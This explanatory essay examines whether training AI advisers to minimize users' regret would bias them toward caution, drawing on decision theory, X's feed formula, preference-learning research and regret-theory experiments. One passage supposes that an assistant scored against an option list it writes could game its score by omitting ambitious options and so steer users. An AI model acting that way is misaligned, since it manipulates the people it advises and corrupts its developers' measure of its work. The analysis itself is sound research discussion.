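# Minimizing users' regret as a goal for AI, and whether it favors defaults and caution

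## What it means to train an AI to minimize regret

People ask AI systems whether to accept a job or sell a house, and the companies that train these systems have to decide what counts as good advice. One candidate is advice that the user does not come to regret. Training a system toward that goal would make it less likely to give the kind of advice that led to choices users later regretted. But people may not regret all mistakes equally. If they regret failed ventures more than missed opportunities, the system may learn to advise against ventures, including many that would have turned out well.

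Whether that happens depends in part on what "regret" means, because psychologists and decision theorists use the word for different things.

### One choice and four kinds of regret

A worker has a job that suits her tolerably well and an offer from a firm in another city. Call her present welfare 0 units, where welfare means how well her life goes for her, whatever she reports about it. If she stays, it remains at 0. If she moves, there is a 60% chance that her life improves by 30 units and a 40% chance that it gets worse by 10. The average result of moving is

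0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−10) = 18 − 4 = +14.

In decision theory, an outcome's utility is a number for how good it is. The expected utility of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. By that standard, she should move. The units measure welfare rather than money, so they already account for how losing a salary can hurt more than gaining an equal one helps. They do not yet include the pain of regret itself.

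Suppose she moves and the new job goes badly. Felt regret is the pain of thinking that she would be better off had she stayed. It requires both a bad result and a better choice that she wishes she had made. Someone who loses a job in a slump that closed every firm in town has good reason to be unhappy, but may have no choice to regret.

She may also picture that unhappy evening before she decides, and turn down the offer to avoid it. Regret that a person expects before choosing is anticipated regret, and it can change a decision even if the feeling itself never arrives. (Regret theory, which economists proposed in 1982, builds a general account of choice on the habit of weighing each outcome against what the other option would have given.)

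A company that runs an AI adviser observes survey answers, complaints and returned purchases, not the feeling or the expectation of regret. These records are reported regret, and they match the feeling only loosely, because many people regret a choice without telling anyone and some complain for other reasons.

In decision theory, regret is how much less the chosen option yielded than the best available option would have, whatever the person feels. If the worker moves and the job goes badly, her shortfall is 10, because staying would have left her at 0. If she stays and the move would have gone well, her shortfall is 30, the largest in the example. But she may never know about it, and could work at the old firm until she retires, feel no regret and say in surveys that she chose well.

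### Why developers look past immediate approval

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. This makes it fluent but doesn't make it helpful, so developers then have people compare or rate its answers. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. The language model comes to produce more of whatever the raters tend to reward, whether or not the developers wanted it.

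Users give such ratings before they can see how the advice turns out. Someone who asks about a job offer can rate the reply within a minute, but the move takes a year to play out. When rating the reply, the user can tell whether it is clear and pleasant to read but can hardly tell whether it is right, so confidence and flattery can earn good ratings. Developers have looked for signals that better reflect the user's welfare. One is hindsight feedback, a rating that people give after seeing the real or simulated consequences of the advice.

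Regret looks like a strong candidate for a training target. A person who regrets following some advice has lived with the result and judged that another choice would have been better, which is close to what a developer wants to know. The weak point is that the person has to know, or guess, how the other choice would have gone.

### A stated goal: "unregretted user-seconds"

One large company, the social network X, has already put regret into the wording of its goal. When X was still called Twitter, its owner, Elon Musk, said the thing to optimize was "unregretted true human user minutes," as Gizmodo quoted him. The usage figure he posted in January 2024 instead counted total time, a seven-day average of 360.7 billion seconds. He preferred this measure as the "hardest to game," according to Robison (2024), *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*. In January 2025,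 Musk again included regret in the goal. "Our goal is to maximize unregretted user-seconds," he wrote in a post that Social Media Today reproduced, and he complained of negativity that "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time."

His complaint has the same form as the worry about chatbot ratings. Time on the platform is the signal X can measure immediately, and anger can increase it without doing the user any good.

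X published the code of a new algorithm for its main feed, called For You, in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, so outsiders can set the goal beside the formula. A model takes a user's past activity and estimates, for each candidate post, how likely this user is to respond in various ways. The description that X (2026) issued with the May version of the code lists fifteen responses. Most are signs of interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, watching a video or lingering over a post (the code's word is "dwell"). Four are signs of dislike: marking the post "not interested," and muting, blocking or reporting. Each predicted probability gets a weight, and the post's score is the sum:

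score = Σ (weight of the response × predicted probability of the response).

Regret is not on the list.

X released the weights in August, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists them as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a link, against −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not a count of what other people did, as the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains in correcting a popular misreading. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, while a 0.1% chance that the viewer taps "not interested" subtracts about 0.043. According to the same blog post, by August the model made about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the viewer would spend on the post. Each second adds 0.004, so by arithmetic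 alone, a predicted half-minute of viewing adds 0.12, more than twice as much as a 10% chance of a like.

The dislike buttons are the closest thing in the formula to reported regret, and X has kept adjusting the weight of one of them, "not interested". The X user Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, put its weight at −55.72 and that of a like at 0.708 in the code of early December. The penalty was therefore equal to about 79 likes, down slightly from about 86.

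Still, someone who taps "not interested" is judging a single post on the spot. Someone who puts the phone down at one in the morning and wishes they had gone to bed at eleven may have tapped none of those buttons, and the formula gives full credit for the predicted viewing time. The formula also has no penalty for failing to show someone a good post, because people can only tap "not interested" on posts they see.

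X may collect data on regret outside its ranking formula. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* mentions a survey that sometimes appears in twelfth place in the feed. Foreground Digital's list of weights has no entry for the survey's answers, but X's engineers could consult them when setting the weights, and the formula would not show this. Commenters on Slashdot also doubted that the published code matches what X runs on its servers. The work X has announced aims to measure time better. In October 2026, Musk described work on predicting how long users view posts and which ones they read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

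Some evidence suggests that the gap Musk complained of is real. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 X users. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed each user on a standard scale of 19 values, then scored the posts in that user's For You feed and in the plain feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. A clash of values isn't the same as regret, since a person can be glad to have read an opposing view, but the finding fits the suspicion that what users engage with differs from what they would approve of on reflection.

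X refers to regret in its slogan, but its published formula uses predicted engagement, so we can't learn from its feed what training on regret would do. To find out, a company would have to collect people's later judgments of their choices and actually train on them.

### The argument for a tilt toward caution

Suppose a company asks users, a year after they followed its AI adviser's recommendations, whether they regret what they did, and trains the adviser to reduce the number of regrets. The argument that such an adviser would become too cautious has four premises.

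1. People who stay put seldom learn what they missed, so they report less regret.
2. When outcomes are equally bad, people regret them more after a change, an act or an unusual choice.
3. Training passes both asymmetries into the advice.
4. The option that the advice then favors is often worse for the user.

Therefore the AI steers users toward caution at the expense of their welfare.

The job example shows how this could work. Suppose a thousand workers move and a thousand stay. About 400 of the movers do badly, and all of them know it because they remember the job they left. About 600 of the stayers miss a better life, but assume that only a quarter of them find out, perhaps because a colleague took the offer instead. If everyone who knows of a better choice reports regret, the company counts 400 regrets among the movers and 150 among the stayers. An adviser that minimizes the count recommends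 staying, and each worker who follows the advice gives up 14 units on average.

That calculation uses only premise 1. Premise 2 could produce the same advice even if all 600 stayers learned what they had missed. If they were half as likely to report regret as people who had moved, the company would count 300 regrets against 400.

The figures for who finds out and who reports are invented, and the result is sensitive both to them and to what the company counts. Suppose the survey asked how large each regret was, and people answered in proportion to what they had lost. The 150 stayers who found out would report 30 units each, or 4,500 in all, and the 400 unlucky movers would report 10 units each, or 4,000 in all, so the adviser would recommend moving. Hidden losses therefore tilt the adviser toward caution only if few enough people discover them to offset their larger size.

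Premises 1 and 2 are claims about human beings, which psychologists can test without any AI. Premise 3 is a claim about machine learning, and it fails if developers correct for the asymmetries or if other training signals overwhelm them. Premise 4 holds in the job example because of the numbers chosen. If the move had a 30% chance of success instead of 60%, its average would fall to +2; at 20%, the average would be −2, and staying would be the better advice. A lean toward staying would also help people who are too eager to leave. The argument works only if the less regretted option is commonly the worse one in the choices that people actually bring to an AI.

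### Five meanings of "caution"

The word "caution" in the conclusion is imprecise. The worker's decision to stay is cautious in five senses, which coincide only because the example is so simple. Staying keeps the status quo. It is the default, meaning what happens if she makes no choice, and it is an omission, since she doesn't need to act. We can suppose it is also the conventional option, which most people in her position would choose and which is therefore the easiest to justify. Finally, it is the low-variance option, meaning that its possible outcomes lie close together, and in this example its only possible outcome is 0.

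With small changes to the story, these no longer coincide. If her contract ends in June unless she signs a renewal, she has to act to keep the status quo, and doing nothing means leaving. If her employer makes everyone choose between renewal and a severance payment, on a form with no box already ticked and no way to skip the question, there is a status quo but no default. If most people in her trade change employers every two years, staying for ten is the unusual choice.

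The separation matters most for risk. Suppose her present firm has an even chance of closing within the year, which would cost her 40 units, while the offer comes from a solid employer and she can expect an outcome between −2 and +6. Staying is now the riskier choice, with an average outcome of −20. An adviser that had learned to avoid change would still tell her to stay, while one that had learned to avoid wide swings in outcome would tell her to take the offer.

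Premise 2 therefore combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. For example, people might regret acts more than omissions without regretting a departure from the status quo more than keeping it. The premise also doesn't mention variance, so an AI that had learned only the regrets described there could leave people exposed to very large risks if they already faced those risks.

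## Regret as a shortfall from the best option

The argument that minimizing regret favors caution is about regret that people feel and report. A developer could instead train an AI on decision-theoretic regret, the shortfall from the best available option. Minimizing the average shortfall does not favor caution.

### Minimizing expected regret is maximizing expected utility

Write u(a, s) for the utility of option a if the world turns out to be in state s. In the job example there are two states: the new job goes well (probability 0.6) or badly (0.4). The regret of an option in a state is

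regret(a, s) = [highest utility any option gives in s] − u(a, s).

To get the expected regret, weight each state by its probability p(s) and add:

expected regret(a) = Σ p(s) × [highest utility in s] − Σ p(s) × u(a, s).

The second sum is the expected utility of a. The first is the utility someone would get on average if they always knew the state in advance and chose the best option for it. It doesn't contain a, so it is the same number, K, for every option. Expected regret is then K minus expected utility, so the option with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected utility. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make the same point in terms of costs.

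The job example illustrates this. With perfect foresight, the worker would move in the good state and stay in the bad one, so K = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. If she stays, she falls short by 30 with probability 0.6, an expected regret of 18. If she moves, she falls short by 10 with probability 0.4, an expected regret of 4. The two expected regrets differ by 14, as do the expected utilities of moving and staying.

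The proof assumes that each shortfall counts in proportion to its size, whereas regret theory in economics allows large regrets to weigh more than proportionally. It also assumes that shortfalls count even when nobody notices them, and that the list of options stays fixed while the AI chooses among them. This last assumption matters a good deal once the AI writes the list.

### Minimax regret and maximin

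Sometimes nobody can supply the probabilities. Under maximin, a rule that doesn't need them, a person chooses the option with the best worst outcome. The worker's worst outcome is 0 if she stays and −10 if she moves, so she stays. She would stay even if the move had a 99% chance of gaining her 3,000 units.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, also ranks options only by their worst cases, but uses the largest shortfall instead of the worst outcome. The largest regret is 30 for staying and 10 for moving, so she moves under this rule.

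Maximin guards against bad outcomes, even when that requires change. If her present firm might close, as in the earlier variation, she would leave under maximin. Minimax regret gives a missed gain of 30 the same weight as a loss of 30, so it does not inherently favor safety.

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, preferred to call this shortfall "loss", because he found "regret" "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that the person always learns how large the shortfall was. The book's first illustration is an even bet that wins or loses one unit. Under maximin, the person declines. Under minimax regret, declining is no better than betting, because declining forgoes one unit if the bet would have won and betting loses one unit if it loses, so both have a largest regret of 1. Savage allows people to randomize, and the minimax regret solution is to toss a fair coin, which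 reduces the largest expected regret to ½. If the worker could randomize too, she would move with probability ¾ and have an expected regret of 7.5 in either state. Few people would make a career decision by chance, and if she has to choose without randomizing, she moves.

Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it can also recommend reckless choices. If the move had only a 20% chance of success, staying would be better. But the largest regrets would still be 30 for staying and 10 for moving, so under minimax regret she would move, even if the chance were 1%. By the 1972 edition of his book, Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

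Planners nevertheless use minimax regret, and Anderson and Zachary explain why they might prefer it to maximin. Suppose a slump could leave the worker at −50 if she stays and −51 if she moves. Under maximin she stays because of that one-unit difference, whatever happens in the other states. If the two numbers were swapped, she would move. Under minimax regret she moves in both cases, because her choice makes little difference in a slump and so produces little regret there.

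Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the smallest worst cost, the equivalent of maximin, gave an average cost of 0.3429. Minimax regret gave 0.3286. The best possible figure, from always choosing the option with the lowest average cost across the two scenarios, is 0.325, so minimax regret came close to it. Minimax regret benefited from the scenarios being equally likely, and it can do badly when they aren't, as the example of the 20% job offer shows.

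### The answer depends on what else is on the list

Suppose two options have payoffs that depend on which of two states occurs. Option A yields 6 in the first state and 2 in the second, while option B yields 2 and 5. Then option C becomes available, which yields 0 and 10.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret, only A and B listed | Largest regret, C also listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
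| A | 6 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | – | 6 |

Minimax regret selects A when the options are A and B, but selects B when C is added. Although C is not chosen, it raises the best attainable payoff from 5 to 10 in state 2, where A does poorly.

Expected regret doesn't have this problem. If state 1 has a 70% probability, the expected utilities are 4.8 for A, 2.9 for B and 3.0 for C. Adding C raises K from 5.7 to 7.2, which adds 1.5 to the expected regret of both A and B, so A's is still the lowest.

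Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option nobody picks should not affect the choice among the others. Removing an option can also change preferences among those that remain. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player who minimizes regret is indifferent among three of four actions, but removing one of those three makes her strictly prefer one of the other two.

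Not every added option has this effect. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option cannot change a minimax regret choice. Another option on the list already beats or equals a dominated option in every state, so adding it never raises the benchmark. For example, a shop could not sway a customer who followed this rule by displaying an overpriced model to make the one next to it look attractive.

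Adding an option that does very well in just one state can change the minimax regret choice. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the unique best in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. Suppose a rival of the new firm also offers the worker a job. If the new firm struggles, the rival thrives and she gains 40 units; if the new firm does well, the rival shrinks and she loses 20. The largest regrets are now 40 for staying, 50 for moving to the new firm and 50 for joining the rival. Under minimax regret she stays, although the new firm's offer is still worth +14 on average, against +4 for the rival's and 0 for staying.

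An assistant that answers "what are my options?" could therefore steer such a user toward staying or leaving without misstating any figures. Anderson and Zachary have a similar worry about firms that propose projects to a public planner, since a firm could submit one project to help another win. The case is plausible, since Britain's National Grid has used a form of minimax regret to choose each year which parts of the electricity network to reinforce.

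Comparing the options two at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the comparisons can go in a circle. Suppose that across three states, D is worth 0, 1 and 3, E is worth 1, 3 and 0, and F is worth 3, 0 and 1. Between D and E, the largest regret is 2 for choosing D and 3 for choosing E, so D beats E. By the same calculation, E beats F and F beats D. A user who started with D and asked an assistant about one pair at a time could switch to F, then to E, then back to D.

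Anderson and Zachary show that there is little room for a better rule that keeps the focus on regret and avoids these effects. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule ranks them by their regrets alone, never counts more regret as an improvement, and doesn't jump when the regrets change slightly. If the rule also respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives, it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities, which is expected utility again with cost as the measure of utility.

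Even expected regret becomes a poor measure if developers score the assistant against a list of options that it controls. In the 70% case, recommending A has an expected regret of 2.4 when C is listed and 0.9 when it isn't. The assistant can improve its score by leaving out C, and can reduce its regret to zero by listing only one option. The user can no longer rely on the equivalence proof, because the assistant chooses the benchmark as well as the advice. An assistant trained this way might learn to omit ambitious options, since those raise the benchmark most in the states where they succeed.

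A developer would have to fix the set of options independently of the assistant, and it isn't obvious what to include. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that it is unclear whether opportunities a person has already passed up should count. If the worker turned down a better offer last spring, counting that offer raises the benchmark for all her remaining options. This changes only the score under expected regret, but under minimax regret it can change what she should do next.

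### Repeated choices reward exploration

Researchers who study learning algorithms often measure cumulative regret. In each round the algorithm picks an option, and its regret is the gap between the best option's average payoff and that of the option it picked. Cumulative regret is the sum of these gaps over all rounds. Keeping it low requires trying unfamiliar options.

Suppose a commuter's usual route is worth 5 units a trip. A new route has a 10% chance of being worth 8 and a 90% chance of being worth 3, and one trip is enough to find out which. For a single trip the usual route is better, because the new one is worth only 3.5 on average. Over 100 trips, never trying the new route has an expected cumulative regret of

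0.1 × (8 − 5) × 100 = 30,

while trying it once and then keeping whichever route is better has an expected cumulative regret of

0.9 × (5 − 3) = 1.8.

Travel times vary from day to day, so an algorithm would need several trips to be reasonably sure which route is best. But testing a bad route adds regret only until the algorithm drops it, while overlooking a better one adds regret on every trip. If an algorithm never tries an option that might be the best, it cannot be sure of bringing its average regret per round toward zero.

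This gives an AI adviser a reason to recommend unfamiliar options, and if anything, the danger is that it recommends them too often. When each round is a different user, the first person to try the new route gives up 1.5 units on average so that others can benefit from what the system learns. That may be acceptable for a commute. But few people change careers often enough to benefit from their own experiments, so the same approach is much harder to defend for a career change unless the user knows about the experiment and agrees to it.

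### Learning preferences from regret

Decision-theoretic regret also appears in work on how to interpret human ratings. When people compare two short stretches of behavior, developers usually assume that they tend to prefer the one that collected more reward along the way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people tend to prefer the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. For each stretch of behavior they compute

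regret = Σ over steps (value of the best action − value of the action taken),

where an action's value is the total reward to expect after taking it and then acting as well as possible. The probability that a person prefers stretch 1 to stretch 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(regret of 2 − regret of 1)).

So two stretches with equal regret each have an even chance, and the odds shift toward the one with less.

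Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so taking it has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The formula gives a 62% chance that a person prefers even the losing gamble to the safe choice. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, playing safe would be better and the preference would reverse. Someone who always preferred the larger reward would rank a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases, so an algorithm could not learn from those rankings alone whether the gamble was worth taking.

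This benchmark is the best decision given what the person could know beforehand, whereas the equivalence proof used the best result in hindsight. For the worker, moving now has a regret of 0 and staying has a regret of 14, instead of 4 and 18, so the gap is still 14. But a worker whose move went badly also has a regret of 0 on this measure, even though she is the person most likely to feel regret.

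To test the model, Knox and colleagues had people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compare short routes of a delivery van on a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. After removing data from people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice people made, compared with 54% and 50%, a real but modest improvement. The van's movements involved no chance, so the experiment didn't test whether people would prefer a good gamble that had lost.

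Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tried changing the question that raters answer, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second wording moved answers slightly toward the regret model, but with nine people in each group the shift was not statistically significant. Showing participants each path's regret had a clear effect, but this requires knowing the true rewards, which developers don't know in practice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that both kinds of answer could be useful, because an AI can learn from judgments of outcomes that winning a lottery is better than losing, and from judgments of decisions that buying the ticket was a mistake.

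Most preference training for language models treats a whole answer as a single decision, and there the two models of preference largely coincide. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, instead look at the steps within an answer. Their method, Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), starts from the regret of a step:

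regret = (value under the best policy) − (value of taking this step and letting the original writer continue).

A policy here is a model's way of choosing each next step, and the original writer is the model that produced the answer in the training data. Nobody knows these values directly, but Kim and colleagues prove that the difference equals

α × [drift − log(π*(step) / π_ref(step))].

The fraction is the step's probability under the best policy, π*, divided by its probability under the model before this training, π_ref. The drift term measures how far the original writer would depart from the best policy after the step, and α sets how strongly training discourages the model from moving away from π_ref. A step has low regret if the best policy favors it and the writer is expected to stay close to that policy afterward. Because the best policy is unknown, the algorithm uses the model being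 trained in its place and adjusts it so that preferred answers have lower regret than rejected ones. Without the drift term, the formula reduces to the score used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method.

Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen models on about 16,000 pairs of answers written by other Qwen models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, the 1.7-billion-parameter version won 36.6% of comparisons after RePO, 34.7% after KTO and 23.9% after DPO, with a correction for answer length. KTO, which gives losses and gains different weights, beat RePO on Arena-Hard, 30.4% to 27.1%. Results in mathematics were also mixed. RePO scored 80.5% on the school problems of GSM8K, against 79.7% for KTO and 77.3% for DPO, but with the 4-billion-parameter model KTO beat RePO on the harder MATH test, 67.4% to 65.5%.

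These scores are evidence that a regret formula can be a good way to learn from comparisons, but they don't measure whether users regret less. For the mathematics training, Kim and colleagues counted correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected, and Knox and colleagues asked people to compare routes for a van. Nobody in either study followed advice about their own life and later reported whether they regretted it.

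## Regret theory in economics

Regret theory is an attempt to describe how people actually choose, which neither expected regret nor minimax regret does. It assumes that people compare each outcome with what the other option would have given them.

Three versions of regret theory appeared in 1982, by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, David Bell, and Peter Fishburn. Sugden recalled in *The history of 'Regret Theory'* (2015) that none of the four knew of the other versions until late on. Loomes and Sugden were colleagues at the University of Newcastle when Loomes asked why economists treat transitivity as an axiom of rationality. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Sugden replied that there wasn't any real justification for it, and the theory they went on to write allows people to violate it.

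### The formula

Suppose a person is choosing between A and B. In each state of the world, which has probability p, A leads to one outcome and B to another. C[A] and C[B] are the "choiceless" utilities of those outcomes, meaning how good each would be for someone who received it without having chosen it, like an unexpected tax rebate. The person chooses A over B if

Σ p × Q(C[A] − C[B]) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the states. At exactly zero, they are indifferent.

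The function Q converts a difference in utility into a weight in the decision. To see where it comes from, suppose that a person's total satisfaction is the choiceless utility of what they got plus a feeling, R, that depends on how much better or worse it was than the alternative. R is positive for rejoicing and negative for felt regret. In a state where A beats B by x, someone who chose A is ahead by x and also has the rejoicing R(x), while someone who chose B has the regret R(−x). A's total advantage in that state is

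Q(x) = x + R(x) − R(−x).

If B beats A by x, every term changes sides, so Q(−x) = −Q(x).

If R is proportional to the difference, so is Q, and the person makes the same choices as someone who maximizes expected utility. Regret can therefore be very painful without changing any decision. It changes decisions only when large differences get more than proportional weight, so economists usually assume that Q is convex for gains, meaning its slope gets steeper as the difference grows. They call this regret aversion. A simple example is Q(x) = x|x|, which squares the difference and keeps its sign, so a difference twice as large counts four times as much.

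With this Q, the worker with the job offer is bolder than before, because missing a gain of 30 weighs nine times as much as suffering a loss of 10. At a 60% chance of success, the sum for moving is 0.6 × 900 − 0.4 × 100 = +500, so she moves. At a 20% chance, the sum is 0.2 × 900 − 0.8 × 100 = +100, so she still moves, even though moving lowers her welfare by 2 units on average. She stays only if the chance falls below 10%.

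The formula also does not distinguish the status quo, the default or the usual choice from other options. Swapping the labels "stay" and "move" changes only the sign of the sum. The theory therefore does not include premise 2 of the argument for a tilt, that people regret a bad result more after a change or an act. To include it, an economist would have to add it, for instance by using different versions of R for acts and omissions.

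### The Allais choices

Part of regret theory's appeal was that it explained choices that expected utility theory could not. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. In Peter Wakker's version, most people prefer €10 million for sure to an 80% chance of €40 million, but most also prefer a 20% chance of €40 million to a 25% chance of €10 million. The second choice is the first with each chance of winning divided by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility must favor the same prize both times.

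Suppose the choiceless utility of nothing is 0, that of €10 million is 8 and that of €40 million is 10. Expected utility then gives a tie in both choices. With Q(x) = x|x|, the sum for the sure €10 million is

0.2 × 8² − 0.8 × 2² = 12.8 − 3.2 = +9.6,

so the person takes the sure prize. The gamble's largest regret is ending up with nothing after turning down a fortune.

For the second choice, suppose each lottery has its own independent draw.

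| Which lottery wins | Probability | Utility of the €10m lottery minus the €40m lottery | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5% | −2 | −0.2 |
| Only €10m | 20% | +8 | +12.8 |
| Only €40m | 15% | −10 | −15.0 |
| Neither | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The total is −2.4, so the person now takes the chance of €40 million, as most people do.

Now suppose that a single draw from 100 tickets decides both lotteries. Tickets 1 to 25 win the €10 million and tickets 1 to 20 win the €40 million. Each lottery has the same prize and odds as before, but the €40 million lottery can no longer win alone. The sum becomes 0.05 × 8² − 0.20 × 2² = +2.4, and the person switches to the €10 million lottery. The overlap between winning tickets can reverse the choice in regret theory but not in any theory that values each lottery on its own, and experimenters can test for this difference.

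### Preferences that go in a circle

Options D, E and F, which produced a circle under minimax regret, also produce one here. Across three states, D is worth 0, 1 and 3, E is worth 1, 3 and 0, and F is worth 3, 0 and 1. If the states are equally likely, all three options offer the same payoffs at the same odds. But with Q(x) = x|x|, D beats E, because D's advantage of 3 in one state counts as 9, while its disadvantages of 1 and 2 in the other states count as 1 and 4, or 5 in total. E beats F and F beats D for the same reason.

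Such circles could explain preference reversal, a puzzle psychologists found in 1971. In Wakker's example, most people choose a 97% chance of $4 over a 31% chance of $16, yet put a higher price on the chance of $16. Han Bleichrodt gave a similar case with three options: a long shot that pays £18 on tickets 1 to 30, a safer bet that pays £8 on tickets 1 to 60, and £4 for sure. If the choiceless utilities of £4, £8 and £18 are 6, 10 and 18, and Q(x) = x|x|, a person prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to £4, and £4 to the safer bet. This person chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet below £4 and the long shot above £4.

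Critics object that a trader could exploit such a person. Suppose a woman holds E. According to the formula, she would pay up to about 0.32 units for each of three swaps: E for D, D for F, and F for E. If each swap costs 0.3, she ends up with E again and has lost 0.9. This money-pump argument is the standard case for calling cyclical preferences irrational. The formula also implies that she would prefer D to a version of E with 0.3 added to every payoff, although that version offers better prizes than D at the same odds.

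Loomes and Sugden (1987) replied in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that a person with cyclical preferences need not get caught in an endless cycle or lose everything to a money pump. They proved this for a generalized theory that covers choices among more than two options. The woman who can reach D, E and F by trading has three options, and her preference between any two may depend on whether the third is available. Sugden (1993) later derived a theory of this kind in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, using axioms close to Savage's but without assuming transitivity.

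In a version of regret theory that economists often use, which follows work by John Quiggin, a person compares each outcome with the best that any option on the list would have given. Under this rule, a longer list can stop the pump. With D, E and F all listed, the best outcome is 3 in every state. D falls short by 3, 2 and 0, E by 2, 0 and 3, and F by 0, 3 and 2. The three are equally good, so she has no reason to pay for a swap. This protects someone who sees the whole list, but a person who gets one offer at a time, and treats each as the last, still loses 0.9 a round.

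Economists also disagree about whether transitivity should apply at all. Sugden argued that most people recognize regret and rejoicing in themselves, that these feelings don't seem irrational, and that someone who takes them into account is still maximizing the expected value of what they will experience. On this view, having D after rejecting E is a different experience from having D after rejecting F, so a cycle of preferences among D, E and F need not be a contradiction. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, went further and suggested that expected utility might be a more convincing guide to what people should do if it included regret. A person might reasonably give up some money to avoid regret, though this is harder to justify if they would never actually feel it.

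### The experimental tests

Loomes and Sugden at first ran no experiments. In 1983 Sarah Lichtenstein, one of the psychologists who discovered preference reversals, visited them, and Sugden got the impression that she thought they were "just armchair economists playing with psychological ideas." They applied to their university for £420 to run experiments, got half from the research committee and the rest from their department, and ran a first pilot in May 1984.

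An experiment Loomes published in 1988 tested the effect of overlap between two options' winning tickets. Bleichrodt described its two questions at the session where Sugden spoke. In both, option A gave a 40% chance of a prize and option B a 60% chance of £12, and participants stated how large A's prize must be for the options to be equally attractive. In one question, A won on tickets 1 to 40 and B on tickets 41 to 100, so they never won together. In the other, A won on tickets 1 to 40 and B on tickets 1 to 60, so B won whenever A did.

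A regret-averse person should ask for a larger prize when the tickets overlap. A then beats B by only the prize minus £12, and regret aversion gives smaller differences disproportionately less weight. If utility is proportional to money and Q(x) = x|x|, the required prizes are £14.70 without overlap and £20.49 with it. Someone who maximized expected utility would ask for £18 both times. The average answers were £17.52 without overlap and £22.58 with it, a gap of about £5 in the predicted direction.

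In 1993 Sugden and Chris Starmer found another explanation. In the question with overlap, B's £12 appeared in two columns of the table of payoffs, one for tickets 1 to 40 and one for tickets 41 to 60. Without overlap it appeared in only one. If people give a prize more weight because they see it twice, they will ask for a larger prize from A even if they feel no regret at all. This is called event-splitting, and researchers can separate it from regret by keeping the number of columns the same and changing only the overlap:

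| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–80 | Tickets 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | A £20, B £0 | A £0, B £12 | A £0, B £12 |
| Some overlap | A £20, B £12 | A £0, B £0 | A £0, B £12 |

B pays £12 in two columns of each row, so event-splitting favors B equally in both rows. If utility is proportional to money and Q(x) = x|x|, regret theory predicts that people will choose A in the top row (+73.6) and, narrowly, B in the bottom row (−3.2).

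According to Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Starmer and Sugden had shown that event-splitting could explain almost all the early evidence for regret aversion. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore used only questions with two events, in which each option paid a different amount in each event, so that no prize appeared twice. They interviewed 55 students in Barcelona one at a time while a computer offered them pairs of bets, and six randomly selected students played one of their choices for real money.

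The questions had two stages. In the first, the computer searched for sums of money spaced evenly in utility. A student might compare a one-in-three chance of €20, and otherwise €16, with a one-in-three chance of a larger prize, and otherwise €11. The computer adjusted the larger prize until the student found the bets about equally good, then replaced the €20 with that prize and repeated the process. Each increase compensated for the same drop from €16 to €11, so each added the same utility, whatever the shape of Q. On average, the sums rose from €20 to €34.6, €47.8, €62.1, €76.8 and €93.3. These steps were also nearly equal in money, so utility was close to linear.

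The second stage measured how much a large difference counts. In one question, the first bet was better by one step with probability ¾, and the second was better by an adjustable amount with probability ¼. The bets balanced when the adjustable difference counted three times as much as one step. If differences counted in proportion to their size, it would have been three steps long. It averaged about 1.7 steps in one set of questions and 2.0 in the other.

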